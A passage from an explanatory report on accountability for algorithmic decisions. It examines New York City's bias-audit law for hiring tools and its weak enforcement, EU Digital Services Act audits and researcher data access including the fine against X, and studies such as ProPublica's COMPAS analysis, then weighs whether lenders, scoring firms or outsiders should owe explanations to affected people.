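If the auditor treats the software as a scoring tool, the employer has to publish only the first row and can omit the second, which shows who had a chance of getting the job. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists this omission among the law's main weaknesses, because employers using the same tool set very different cut-offs.

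### What the ratio leaves open

A ratio of 0.75 has many possible causes. The software may mark people down for career breaks, or its developer may have trained it on the records of a mostly male workforce. Or fewer of the women who applied may have had the experience the job needs. To find out, an auditor could resubmit altered CVs or compare men and women with similar experience, but the law doesn't require either.

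The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job. A program that gave every applicant a random score would have a ratio close to 1 for every group if enough people applied. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real records, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results revealed nothing about how the tool treats people.

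Even a well-made audit would be of little use to Ana. Suppose 100 women applied and 30 advanced. If women had advanced at the same rate as men, 40 would have, so the gap amounts to ten of the 70 women turned down. The audit cannot identify those ten. Even if the ratio were 1, the software could still have misread Ana's two months in hospital as unemployment. Auditors only have to report results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a tool could penalise people for illness or disability without affecting any required figure.

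### Who is liable, who has the data and who pays

Only the employer has to ensure that an audit takes place. The city has authority over employers in its territory, while many hiring software vendors are based elsewhere. But the vendor usually trains and maintains the model, and often neither the employer nor its auditor can inspect the system's inner workings or its training data.

The city lets employers that use the same tool pool their records for an audit, which helps small firms that have hired too few people to produce meaningful figures. But Gerchick and colleagues note that an employer may rely on an audit containing little or none of its own data, and that readers often cannot tell. They found apparently identical results for HireVue's hiring tools in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Someone reading JetBlue's audit to learn how its applicants fared may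 therefore have seen results that partly reflected applicants to other companies.

Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. They also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that people performed under that name. The law defines an independent auditor as one with no financial stake in the employer or the product, but the employer or vendor normally pays for the audit, so an auditor who publishes harsh results could lose next year's contract.

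Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor who reported whether tools had "passed" various standards, sometimes when data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on any point. This suggests that the auditor was lenient but doesn't prove it, since a client who received a failing audit might never have posted it.

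Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that employers had paid them to audit tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Some auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues explain why withholding an audit can cost an employer less than publishing it. If the city counted one violation a day, at $1,500 each, an employer that ignored the law for a year would owe at most $547,500. A published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants win a much larger sum in court.

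### Looking for the audits

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers and see what a job seeker would find. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking for an audit and a notice to candidates.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
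| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The other 380 were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided that theirs were exempt, and others may email the notice after a person applies, which the students could not observe because they submitted no applications. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or has no duty under it. They wrote to the employers to check, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York.

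The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students probably had an easier time than most job seekers, because they had an hour's training and knew what the documents should look like. They still clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit, often without success. Only 31% of the documents they recorded as possible audits were audits. One employer had posted an audit beneath a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

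The audits were hard to understand as well as hard to find. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, mostly tables with little explanation, and the researchers judged that none contained enough information to help someone decide whether to apply.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software doesn't rank applicants, so the true gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

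| Problem or result | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No date for the employer's first use of the tool, which the law requires | 86% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No indication of which jobs the tool was for | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

Auditors divide by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Ratios above 1 usually appeared because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

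The missing data do more damage. Applicants don't have to give their race or sex, and the auditor leaves out those who decline. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

$$\frac{s}{n+x}\le\text{selection rate}\le\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 women advanced. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate could be as low as 20% (30 of 150) if none of the 50 advanced, or as high as 53% (80 of 150) if all did. With the men's rate fixed at 40%, the published ratio is 0.75, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.33.

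When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the published audits, the lower limit fell below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. They concede that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Under either assumption, an employer cannot safely claim from such an audit that its tool is free of bias. Some vendors have made that claim, including one that wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

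Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios in their sample were below 0.8. That figure is not directly comparable to the 53% in the table, which is the share of audits with at least one low ratio. An audit that reports two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and every combination of the two contains 23 ratios, so many audits will contain a low ratio even if low ratios are rare. Both samples also include only what employers chose to publish. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and did not answer when they asked why.

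Some employers also erased older audits by posting each new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file every audit with the city, which would keep them all in one public place and in a standard format.

### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was ineffective (Audit 2024-N-6, December 2025). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post.

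People who tried to complain may not have got through. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a better helpline, Ana would have to know that the software had ranked her and that the recruiter had relied mainly on its ranking before she could complain about a missing audit, and she could not learn either fact from a rejection email.

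The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the data, the auditors' independence and how employers had posted the results. These violations are unproven, but the difference suggests that the department's reviewers missed a good deal. They had not consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

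The department took the names of the 32 companies it checked from lists of published audits that the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Its review therefore could not have included an employer that used a covered tool but published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain or set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

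### Changes in 2026

Since then the city has changed the department more than the law. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In an autumn speech, Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

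More staff would help with the complaints and the reviews, but employers could still decide that their tools are exempt, because the definition gives them that discretion. The New York City Council passed a further measure on hiring tools, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), but it orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees and does not change private employers' duties.

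### The yearly audits of large platforms

The EU requires much broader audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, each company must pay for an independent audit every year. It must give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises, which New York's auditors have to negotiate for. The auditor must give an opinion of positive, positive with comments or negative, and recommend changes unless the opinion is fully positive. The company must respond to the recommendations and publish the report, though it may remove confidential information.

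These audits cover the platform's duties under the act, including the duty to give users specific reasons when it removes their posts. An auditor therefore has to consider whether a stock sentence repeated millions of times meets that duty, a question no single user can raise. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, but the act forbids fees that depend on the result and bars auditors who have recently sold the platform other services related to the matters audited. Local Law 144 contains much less about auditor independence.

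### Patterns that no single notice reveals

Despite their faults, bias audits can detect differences between groups that individual explanations cannot. Even if the employer truthfully told Ana that she had too little experience, only someone with the results for all 310 applicants could see whether that requirement excluded far more women than men.

The New York audits have revealed some differences of this kind. Gerchick and colleagues looked separately at each set of results, by sex, by race and by the two combined, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of them. None of these came from a comparison by sex alone, so an employer that compared only men with women would have missed them all. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had fared worse than a group of white ones. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance, because the combined groups are often small, but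 an investigator can use them to decide where to look first.

Lawyers, regulators and employers choosing between products are probably best able to use the figures. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law would normally see such data only after someone had complained. A public audit lets the agency see the data earlier, which is useful to it but also makes employers reluctant to publish their audits.

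Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices rather than audits. The notices will contain less than a May 2026 summary of the bill suggested, because the final version no longer requires employers to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Applicants will learn the tool's name and purpose and which data it analyses. Courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias, so employers still have some reason to commission audits. But they can keep the results private and disclose them only if someone sues and the results are favourable.

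## What can outside researchers find out that a company's own account leaves out?

Outside researchers can show that a system treats one group worse than another, that it makes particular kinds of mistakes, or that its developers knew of a problem. Their findings depend mainly on what they can get access to. Since October 2025, EU law has let some of them apply for the internal data of very large online platforms, but by mid-September 2026 regulators had not approved any applications. The law does not cover lenders or employers as such.

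### Who chooses the question

Auditors hired to meet a legal requirement answer the questions the law sets. New York's bias auditors compare selection rates but don't have to check whether the software misreads hospital stays. The auditors that platforms hire under the EU's Digital Services Act have mostly checked procedures, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). It also reports that X, formerly Twitter, switched auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round.

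Outside researchers can choose their own questions and publish answers the company dislikes, but a company that helps them voluntarily can stop at any time. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later.

### Sending matched applications

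Researchers can test an employer without its cooperation by sending fictitious applications that differ in one respect, such as whether the name suggests a Black or a white applicant. If they assign the names at random, a large enough difference in replies shows that the name mattered. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. They reported in 2022 that applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back.

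They needed so many applications because small gaps are hard to tell from chance. If a share *p* of applicants normally hear back, the number needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* is roughly:

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If a quarter of applicants hear back, detecting a two-point gap in callback rates between two groups takes about 7,500 applications per group, while a ten-point gap takes only 300. Few employers advertise enough jobs for the larger test. So a researcher can measure a small average gap across many companies without being able to tell whether Ana's would-be employer contributes to it.

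The test also cannot separate the software's effect from that of the recruiter who reads its ranking. A researcher with direct access to a model can isolate the model's effect. Agarwal and colleagues did this with altered mortgage files, but they could not test the systems that lenders use. Sending fictitious files to a bank is risky because knowingly making a false statement on a loan application to most American banks is a federal crime. Testers usually stop at an enquiry, before the software scores an application.

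### What court records revealed about COMPAS

Public records show what happened to real people. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica used Florida's public-records law to get the scores that COMPAS, a commercial program, had given defendants in Broward County. COMPAS predicts whether a person will commit another crime, and American judges have used it in decisions about bail and sentencing. The reporters matched the scores of more than 7,000 people to later arrest records:

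| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk by COMPAS. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the proper test was how often defendants with a given score reoffended, because a judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend. By that measure, a score meant about the same for both groups.

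Both sides had calculated correctly, and mathematicians soon proved that no realistic score could have satisfied both. Let *p* be the share of a group who are arrested again, *v* the share of its high scores that prove right, and *m* the share of its reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of harmless people who get a high score is then:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

If *v* were 61% and *m* were 38% for both groups, the score would still wrongly flag 42% of harmless Black defendants and 26% of harmless white ones, because *p* differs. Northpointe's defence therefore explains much of the gap, but the gap still affects the people in the second row. The value of *p* is also open to dispute, because it counts arrests, not crimes, and police may arrest Black people more readily.

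ProPublica published its data, so others could check its work. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in the sample, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The error makes the figures in the first and last rows too high but barely affects the middle two.

ProPublica's reporters could measure COMPAS's errors from its results, but they couldn't recover the formula it uses to calculate scores. Using a statistical model, they estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records. Cynthia Rudin and two colleagues objected that the model oversimplified the role of age. When they allowed for a more complex role, they did not find good evidence that the score depended on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history.

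### Scores donated by the people who received them

Private companies are rarely subject to public-records laws, but their customers can ask for their own data and pass it on. In 2018 two German organisations, AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland, asked people to request their files from SCHUFA and donate them. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed more than 2,000 files. They found that some people had poor credit scores even though SCHUFA held nothing negative about them.

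SCHUFA objected that the donors did not represent the population. People with a grievance are more likely to take part, so the donors' files are a poor basis for estimating how many Germans have an undeserved score. But researchers can still use the files to identify individual cases. If Ana and a hundred other refused applicants pooled their files, a researcher could look for outdated card balances without a representative sample.

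### Looking inside

In June 2025, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave the reporters access to the model and its results. It had tried to make the model fair, but an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers adjusted the training data to correct this, but when the city tried the new version on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The city dropped the project.

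An outsider who tested only the final version would have found the second bias, but not the first bias or the repair made between them. With internal access, the reporters could follow the developers' decisions from one version to the next. But they had that access because Amsterdam agreed to it, and an organisation with more to hide would probably have refused.

Stephen Casper and colleagues made a related argument about large AI models in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). People who can only submit inputs and read outputs may miss failures that their tests never trigger. Access to a model's internal calculations lets them search for failures more efficiently, and documents and training data help them understand where the failures come from. Different questions about the tool that ranked Ana 74th would need different access:

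| Question | What a researcher would need |
|---|---|
| Would Ana rank higher if her CV had a man's name? | The chance to submit altered CVs to the same version |
| Do women with similar experience rank lower? | Real applications, rankings and applicants' sex |
| Does the model use career breaks as a stand-in for sex? | The model, or a great many altered CVs |
| Did the developer know? | Test reports, version history and internal messages |
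| Did the recruiter just follow the ranking? | The employer's records, or an interview |

The developer cannot answer the last question, however open it is.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires some companies to give researchers access to their data. The duty applies only to very large platforms and search engines that the European Commission has formally designated, which must also pay for yearly audits. Researchers must use the data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, minors or fundamental rights.

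Article 40 has separate rules for public and internal data. The Irish media regulator describes both in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is established |
| Who may apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests who disclose their funding and can protect the data | The same, but only if they belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge |
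| Typical data | Posts that anyone can see | Tests of new features, data behind recommendations |
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a set of detailed rules that supplement a law, sets out how researchers can request internal data from platforms. The data it mentions include records of what users saw, advertisement prices and logs of changes to moderation systems. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also request unlisted data.

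Researchers apply through an online portal and must show that the data are necessary for their research and that their university can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how to provide them. The platform can ask for changes and propose mediation, but the regulator makes the final decision. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has most of the work because it was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services when it published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

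According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the list of services includes LinkedIn and, since August 2026, ChatGPT, which the Commission treats as a search engine. A researcher could therefore ask whether LinkedIn's software shows job advertisements to fewer women. But the company that built Ana's hiring tool and the firm that scored her for the bank are not on the list, so Article 40 gives nobody access to their records.

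### The first applications

On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how the Irish regulator turned them down the following February on five of the seven conditions. The regulator did not accept their proof that they worked for a university because the documents were not in one of its official languages. They had also given too little detail about security, their independence from commercial interests and why they needed the data.

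They had treated the request like a grant application and now think of it as a legal procedure that a university must prepare with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. They accept that such sensitive data need strict safeguards. But their team failed even with a legal scholar and experience of an official pilot project, and a small university will find the procedure harder still.

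National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In September, the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg that regulators still had not approved any applications (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

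### The decision against X

Platforms themselves decide who gets access to public data. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports that a Berlin-based tracking project found X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers, and the rest concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. Republicans on a US House committee published the text of the decision, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), in January.

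*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the European Commission's decision to fine X. For five months after the duty to give researchers access to data began, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of them. Only three employees, all part-time, worked on the requests. X turned people away because they lived outside the EU, and directed rejected applicants to a service that cost at least $5,000 a month. It also banned scraping (using a program to copy what a website displays). The Commission ruled that researchers who need only public data don't have to belong to an institution or live in the EU, that access must be free, and that X may not forbid eligible researchers to scrape.

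X, its parent company X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk challenged the decision in the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. X.AI Holdings argues, among other things, that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). If the court agrees, other platforms could also narrow the access they give.

In July the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms on scraping, and has six months to deliver them before an outside audit. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, suspects X may only want to avoid daily penalties, and says researchers will have to apply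 again to find out.

### What the official data leave out

Researchers who get access may receive less than users see. Bekavac and Palmieri checked this with test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post the apps recommended, along with the data sent with it, and then requested the same posts through the companies' official research tools.

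Instagram's tool excluded 49.35% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. TikTok sent a user's browser 186 pieces of data with a post but offered researchers only 32 of them. The missing data included labels showing that the platform had moderated a post or reduced its reach. A researcher using only the official data could study what users posted but would learn little about what the platform did with those posts.

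Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had collected the posts independently. They want X's auditor to make the same comparison, so that the audit checks whether the data are complete, not just whether X has an application form.

### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Collecting data independently often breaks a website's terms of use. In 2021 Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch, which had been studying Instagram, and Marsh and Seiling describe X as especially quick to sue researchers. American researchers who wanted to create false profiles to test job websites for discrimination went to court because they feared prosecution under an anti-hacking law. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a site's terms is not by itself a crime under that law. The ruling did not stop companies from suing or blocking accounts.

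Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for research on AI models in 2024. Companies would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts if they test systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. Such a promise depends on the company's goodwill, so a law would protect researchers better. The Commission's ruling against X provides some of that protection, but X has promised only to stop forbidding scraping in its contracts and could still block scraping programs.

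### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Companies have some reason to worry about privacy when they share data with outside researchers. Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a university researcher's app and used it for political campaigns. Regulators can reduce the risk by requiring researchers to work in a secure environment that the data never leaves. Privacy is a weaker objection when a company already sells the data, as X did.

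The delegated act treats trade secrets similarly. Commercial interests can justify stricter security, but they don't automatically justify refusing access. This seems a better rule than withholding the data, because a researcher can usually report a system's error rate without revealing how the system works.

That also partly answers the worry that people will game a system once they know its rules. A welfare applicant who learned which entries trigger an investigation might leave them out, but publishing how often the system wrongly flags women doesn't help anyone cheat. However, if the data can't leave the secure environment, other researchers may be unable to check the result, and an error like ProPublica's could go unnoticed.

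### Who pays, and who hears the result

Large platforms pay an annual fee towards the Commission's supervision, but universities, foundations and donors pay most of the researchers' costs. Researchers therefore tend to study what they can get funding for. Their findings are more credible because the company doesn't fund them, but a study of a small scoring firm will probably go unfunded because no one is required to pay for it.

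Article 40 requires vetted researchers to publish their results, but it does not require anyone to tell the users concerned. Even a well-publicised finding may reach them only indirectly. In July 2016, weeks after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on Eric Loomis's objection that a judge had considered his COMPAS score in sentencing him. The court let judges keep using the scores, and Loomis never learned how the program had weighed his answers. But the court ordered that reports containing the scores warn judges that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

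## Who is best placed to carry the duty?

The deployer is best placed to answer the affected person, because it made the decision and can change it. But it often cannot give the true reasons unless the developer supplies them, and neither company has much incentive to look for faults in its own system. Some scholars also think the law requires the wrong thing, and that companies should have to justify their decisions as well as explain them.

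### The bank

The case for making Ana's bank answer for the refusal rests on four claims:

- it chose to use the score;
- it deals with Ana;
- it can reverse the decision;
- if the law accepts no excuses, it will demand better explanations from the scoring firm.

Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that every automated decision exists because an organisation chose to automate it. The bank chose to buy the score, so it is responsible for relying on it, even though it had no say in how the scoring firm weighted late payments.

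A stronger argument for giving the bank the duty is that it can reverse the decision. Even if the scoring firm explained Ana's score of 540 perfectly and admitted that her card balance was out of date, she would still have no loan until the bank reopened her application. The AI Act follows the same logic. In the chain of information that Punzi and colleagues draw from it, only the deployer, here the bank, talks to the applicant.

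Lawyers make a similar argument about injuries. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, considers the view that a company using an AI system should take on the system's whole share of the fault, as an employer does for an employee. In its reference calculation, adding the AI system's 15% to the deployer's own share makes 55%, while the user keeps 35% and the victim 10%. If jurors moved some of the 15% to the victim instead, the victim would get less compensation. Ana is in a comparable position, because unless the bank has to answer for the scoring firm's part in the refusal, she is worse off for not knowing about that part.

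American lending offers some evidence that a strict duty improves what vendors supply. Vendors of credit scores there routinely send lenders a few reason codes with each score, because lenders need them for the notices they must give applicants. But the vendors have little reason to supply more than the notices require.

A small credit union has less influence over a scoring firm than a big bank does. If it asks how the score works, the firm can point to its standard contract and risk little by losing a customer with 4,000 members. The credit union can then break the law, stop using the score, or switch to a scorecard simple enough to explain without help. Switching might be good for applicants, but a cautious credit union might also stop lending to anyone whose file is hard to judge. Small lenders would do better if an association negotiated one contract for them all, or if the law entitled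 them to the information, as Colorado's does in part.

### The scoring firm

The argument for the developer borrows from the economics of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For example, a $20 guard on a saw might prevent injuries that users could otherwise avoid only by never losing concentration. The manufacturer should pay for those injuries, because it will then fit the guard. By analogy, whoever can produce a good explanation at the lowest cost should have the duty to explain.

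The scoring firm is probably best placed to explain Ana's score. Hopkins and colleagues note that one common kind of explanation, which tests how small changes to a file affect the output, can take hundreds or thousands of queries to the model. If the bank pays 50 cents per score and has to score 500 altered versions of Ana's file, explaining her refusal would cost it $250. The scoring firm can run its own software for almost nothing and build one explanation tool for all its customers.

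It has the same problem as the bank, however, with the model it licenses from someone else. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that if the law requires explanations, policymakers must either keep such chains short and narrow or make suppliers explain their models more accurately as the chain grows.

The developer is at a disadvantage because it doesn't know what its customers do with its product. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, imagine a lender that automatically refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 50%, and a credit union that sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. An applicant at 55% has no chance with the lender but might persuade the loan officer, yet the developer would explain the 55% the same way in both cases. They add that a predatory lender could use the same prediction to find people it can overcharge.

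Customers may also alter the product. Hopkins and colleagues found that a company that adapts another company's model can undo a fairness constraint the developer built in, though doing so sets back its other goals somewhat. The developer's account of how the model treats different groups may then be inaccurate.

Some of these gaps are easy to close. The scoring firm usually writes the contract, so it could require lenders to report their cut-offs and could then tell Ana that she needed 575. Finding out whether a loan officer had read her file would be harder. It is also unclear whose explanation would count. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that there are few or no standards for explanations that cross from one organisation to another, and asks whether explaining the last system in the chain is enough. If it were, the bank could just tell Ana that her score of 540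 was below the cut-off of 575.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can negotiate at no cost will settle on the cheapest arrangement wherever the law puts the burden. If the two companies could do that, it would hardly matter which of them owed the explanation. The bank would pay the scoring firm to explain its scores, or the scoring firm would pay the bank to report its cut-off. The small credit union cannot negotiate, so where the law puts the burden matters a great deal to its members. When it was unclear who could avoid an accident most cheaply, Calabresi suggested choosing the party that could most easily pay others to act. Here too that is probably the scoring firm, which already has a contract with every lender that uses its score.

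Unlike someone who loses a finger to a saw, Ana doesn't know what harmed her. She has no idea that she was refused the loan because of an outdated card balance, so she makes no claim, and neither company pays damages for the bad explanation. Giving the duty to the party that can explain most cheaply works only if someone can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### Outsiders

Researchers, journalists and campaigners don't sell the score, so they have no stake in making it look good, though they may prefer a striking result to a dull one.

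Outside researchers often find a problem without finding its cause. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney studied the Google advertisements that appeared when she searched for 2,184 names on two websites. On one site, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, point out that Sweeney could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or society was at fault.

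Outsiders also have no duty to answer anyone. Ana cannot make a university look into her loan, and a newspaper will investigate only if her case makes a story. A public body can be independent and still have to respond. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, takes complaints about lenders free of charge and can require lenders to hand over information. But it acts only when someone complains, so the applicant has to take the first step.

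### What is left for Ana

Laws on explanation rarely give the affected person a duty, but most of these laws depend on her work. She has to notice that software was involved, ask for an explanation, understand it and contest the decision. If half of the refused applicants who reached each step completed it, only one in sixteen would complete all four.

Edwards and Veale call the belief that explanation rights put people in control a "transparency fallacy". They compare it to online consent, where people tick a box under a privacy policy they haven't read and the company treats this as a free choice. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. Edwards and Veale think explanation rights may be weaker still than consent, because the explanation may be too poor to help even the most capable reader. They also cite Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who warn that people can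 work hard to understand a system and then find they have little power to change it.

People can't use some of their rights until they have an explanation. The GDPR, for example, has stricter rules for automated decisions based on sensitive data such as race. To rely on them, Ana would have to know that the system used her race, and she would need the explanation to find that out.

Selbst and Barocas make the related objection that advice on how to get a better result shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the people who designed the system to the people it affects. A letter telling Ana to pay down her card leaves the scoring rule unquestioned and makes her responsible for overcoming the refusal.

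Individual effort is also a poor way to fix a fault that affects many people. Suppose the scoring firm updates card balances only every three months, so 5,000 people have outdated entries. Ana could spend a Saturday correcting hers, but the other 4,999 would stay wrong. The firm could fix most of them by updating its records every month, but one complaint won't persuade it to.

### Why individual rights may still be necessary

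Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, argues that individual rights and oversight of whole systems depend on each other. She describes three kinds of concern about automated decisions: that they offend people's dignity and autonomy, that their reasoning may not be legitimate, and that they cause harm through error or bias. Regulators can reduce error and bias across a whole system. But even if the scoring firm made almost no mistakes, Ana could want to know what grounds a company had for judging her. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address the concerns about dignity and legitimacy.

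She also expects oversight to fail if regulators and companies run it between themselves, with no accountability to the public. Individual explanations can help provide that accountability. *Binary Governance* describes how journalists or campaigners could collect people's stories and use them to embarrass a company or drive its customers away. Journalists did something similar with the donated SCHUFA files, and enough complaints about outdated card balances might reveal the three-month delay.

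This is a good reason to keep individual rights even if few people use them, because a small group may be enough. The work is still just as hard for that group, and Kaminski leaves open whether the explanations people get under the GDPR will be good enough. Like Kaminski, Edwards and Veale look beyond individual rights, to the GDPR's impact assessments and privacy seals. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri treat those assessments as a link between the two approaches, because a company that has studied its whole system can use what it learned to explain individual decisions.

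### Understanding a rule and accepting it

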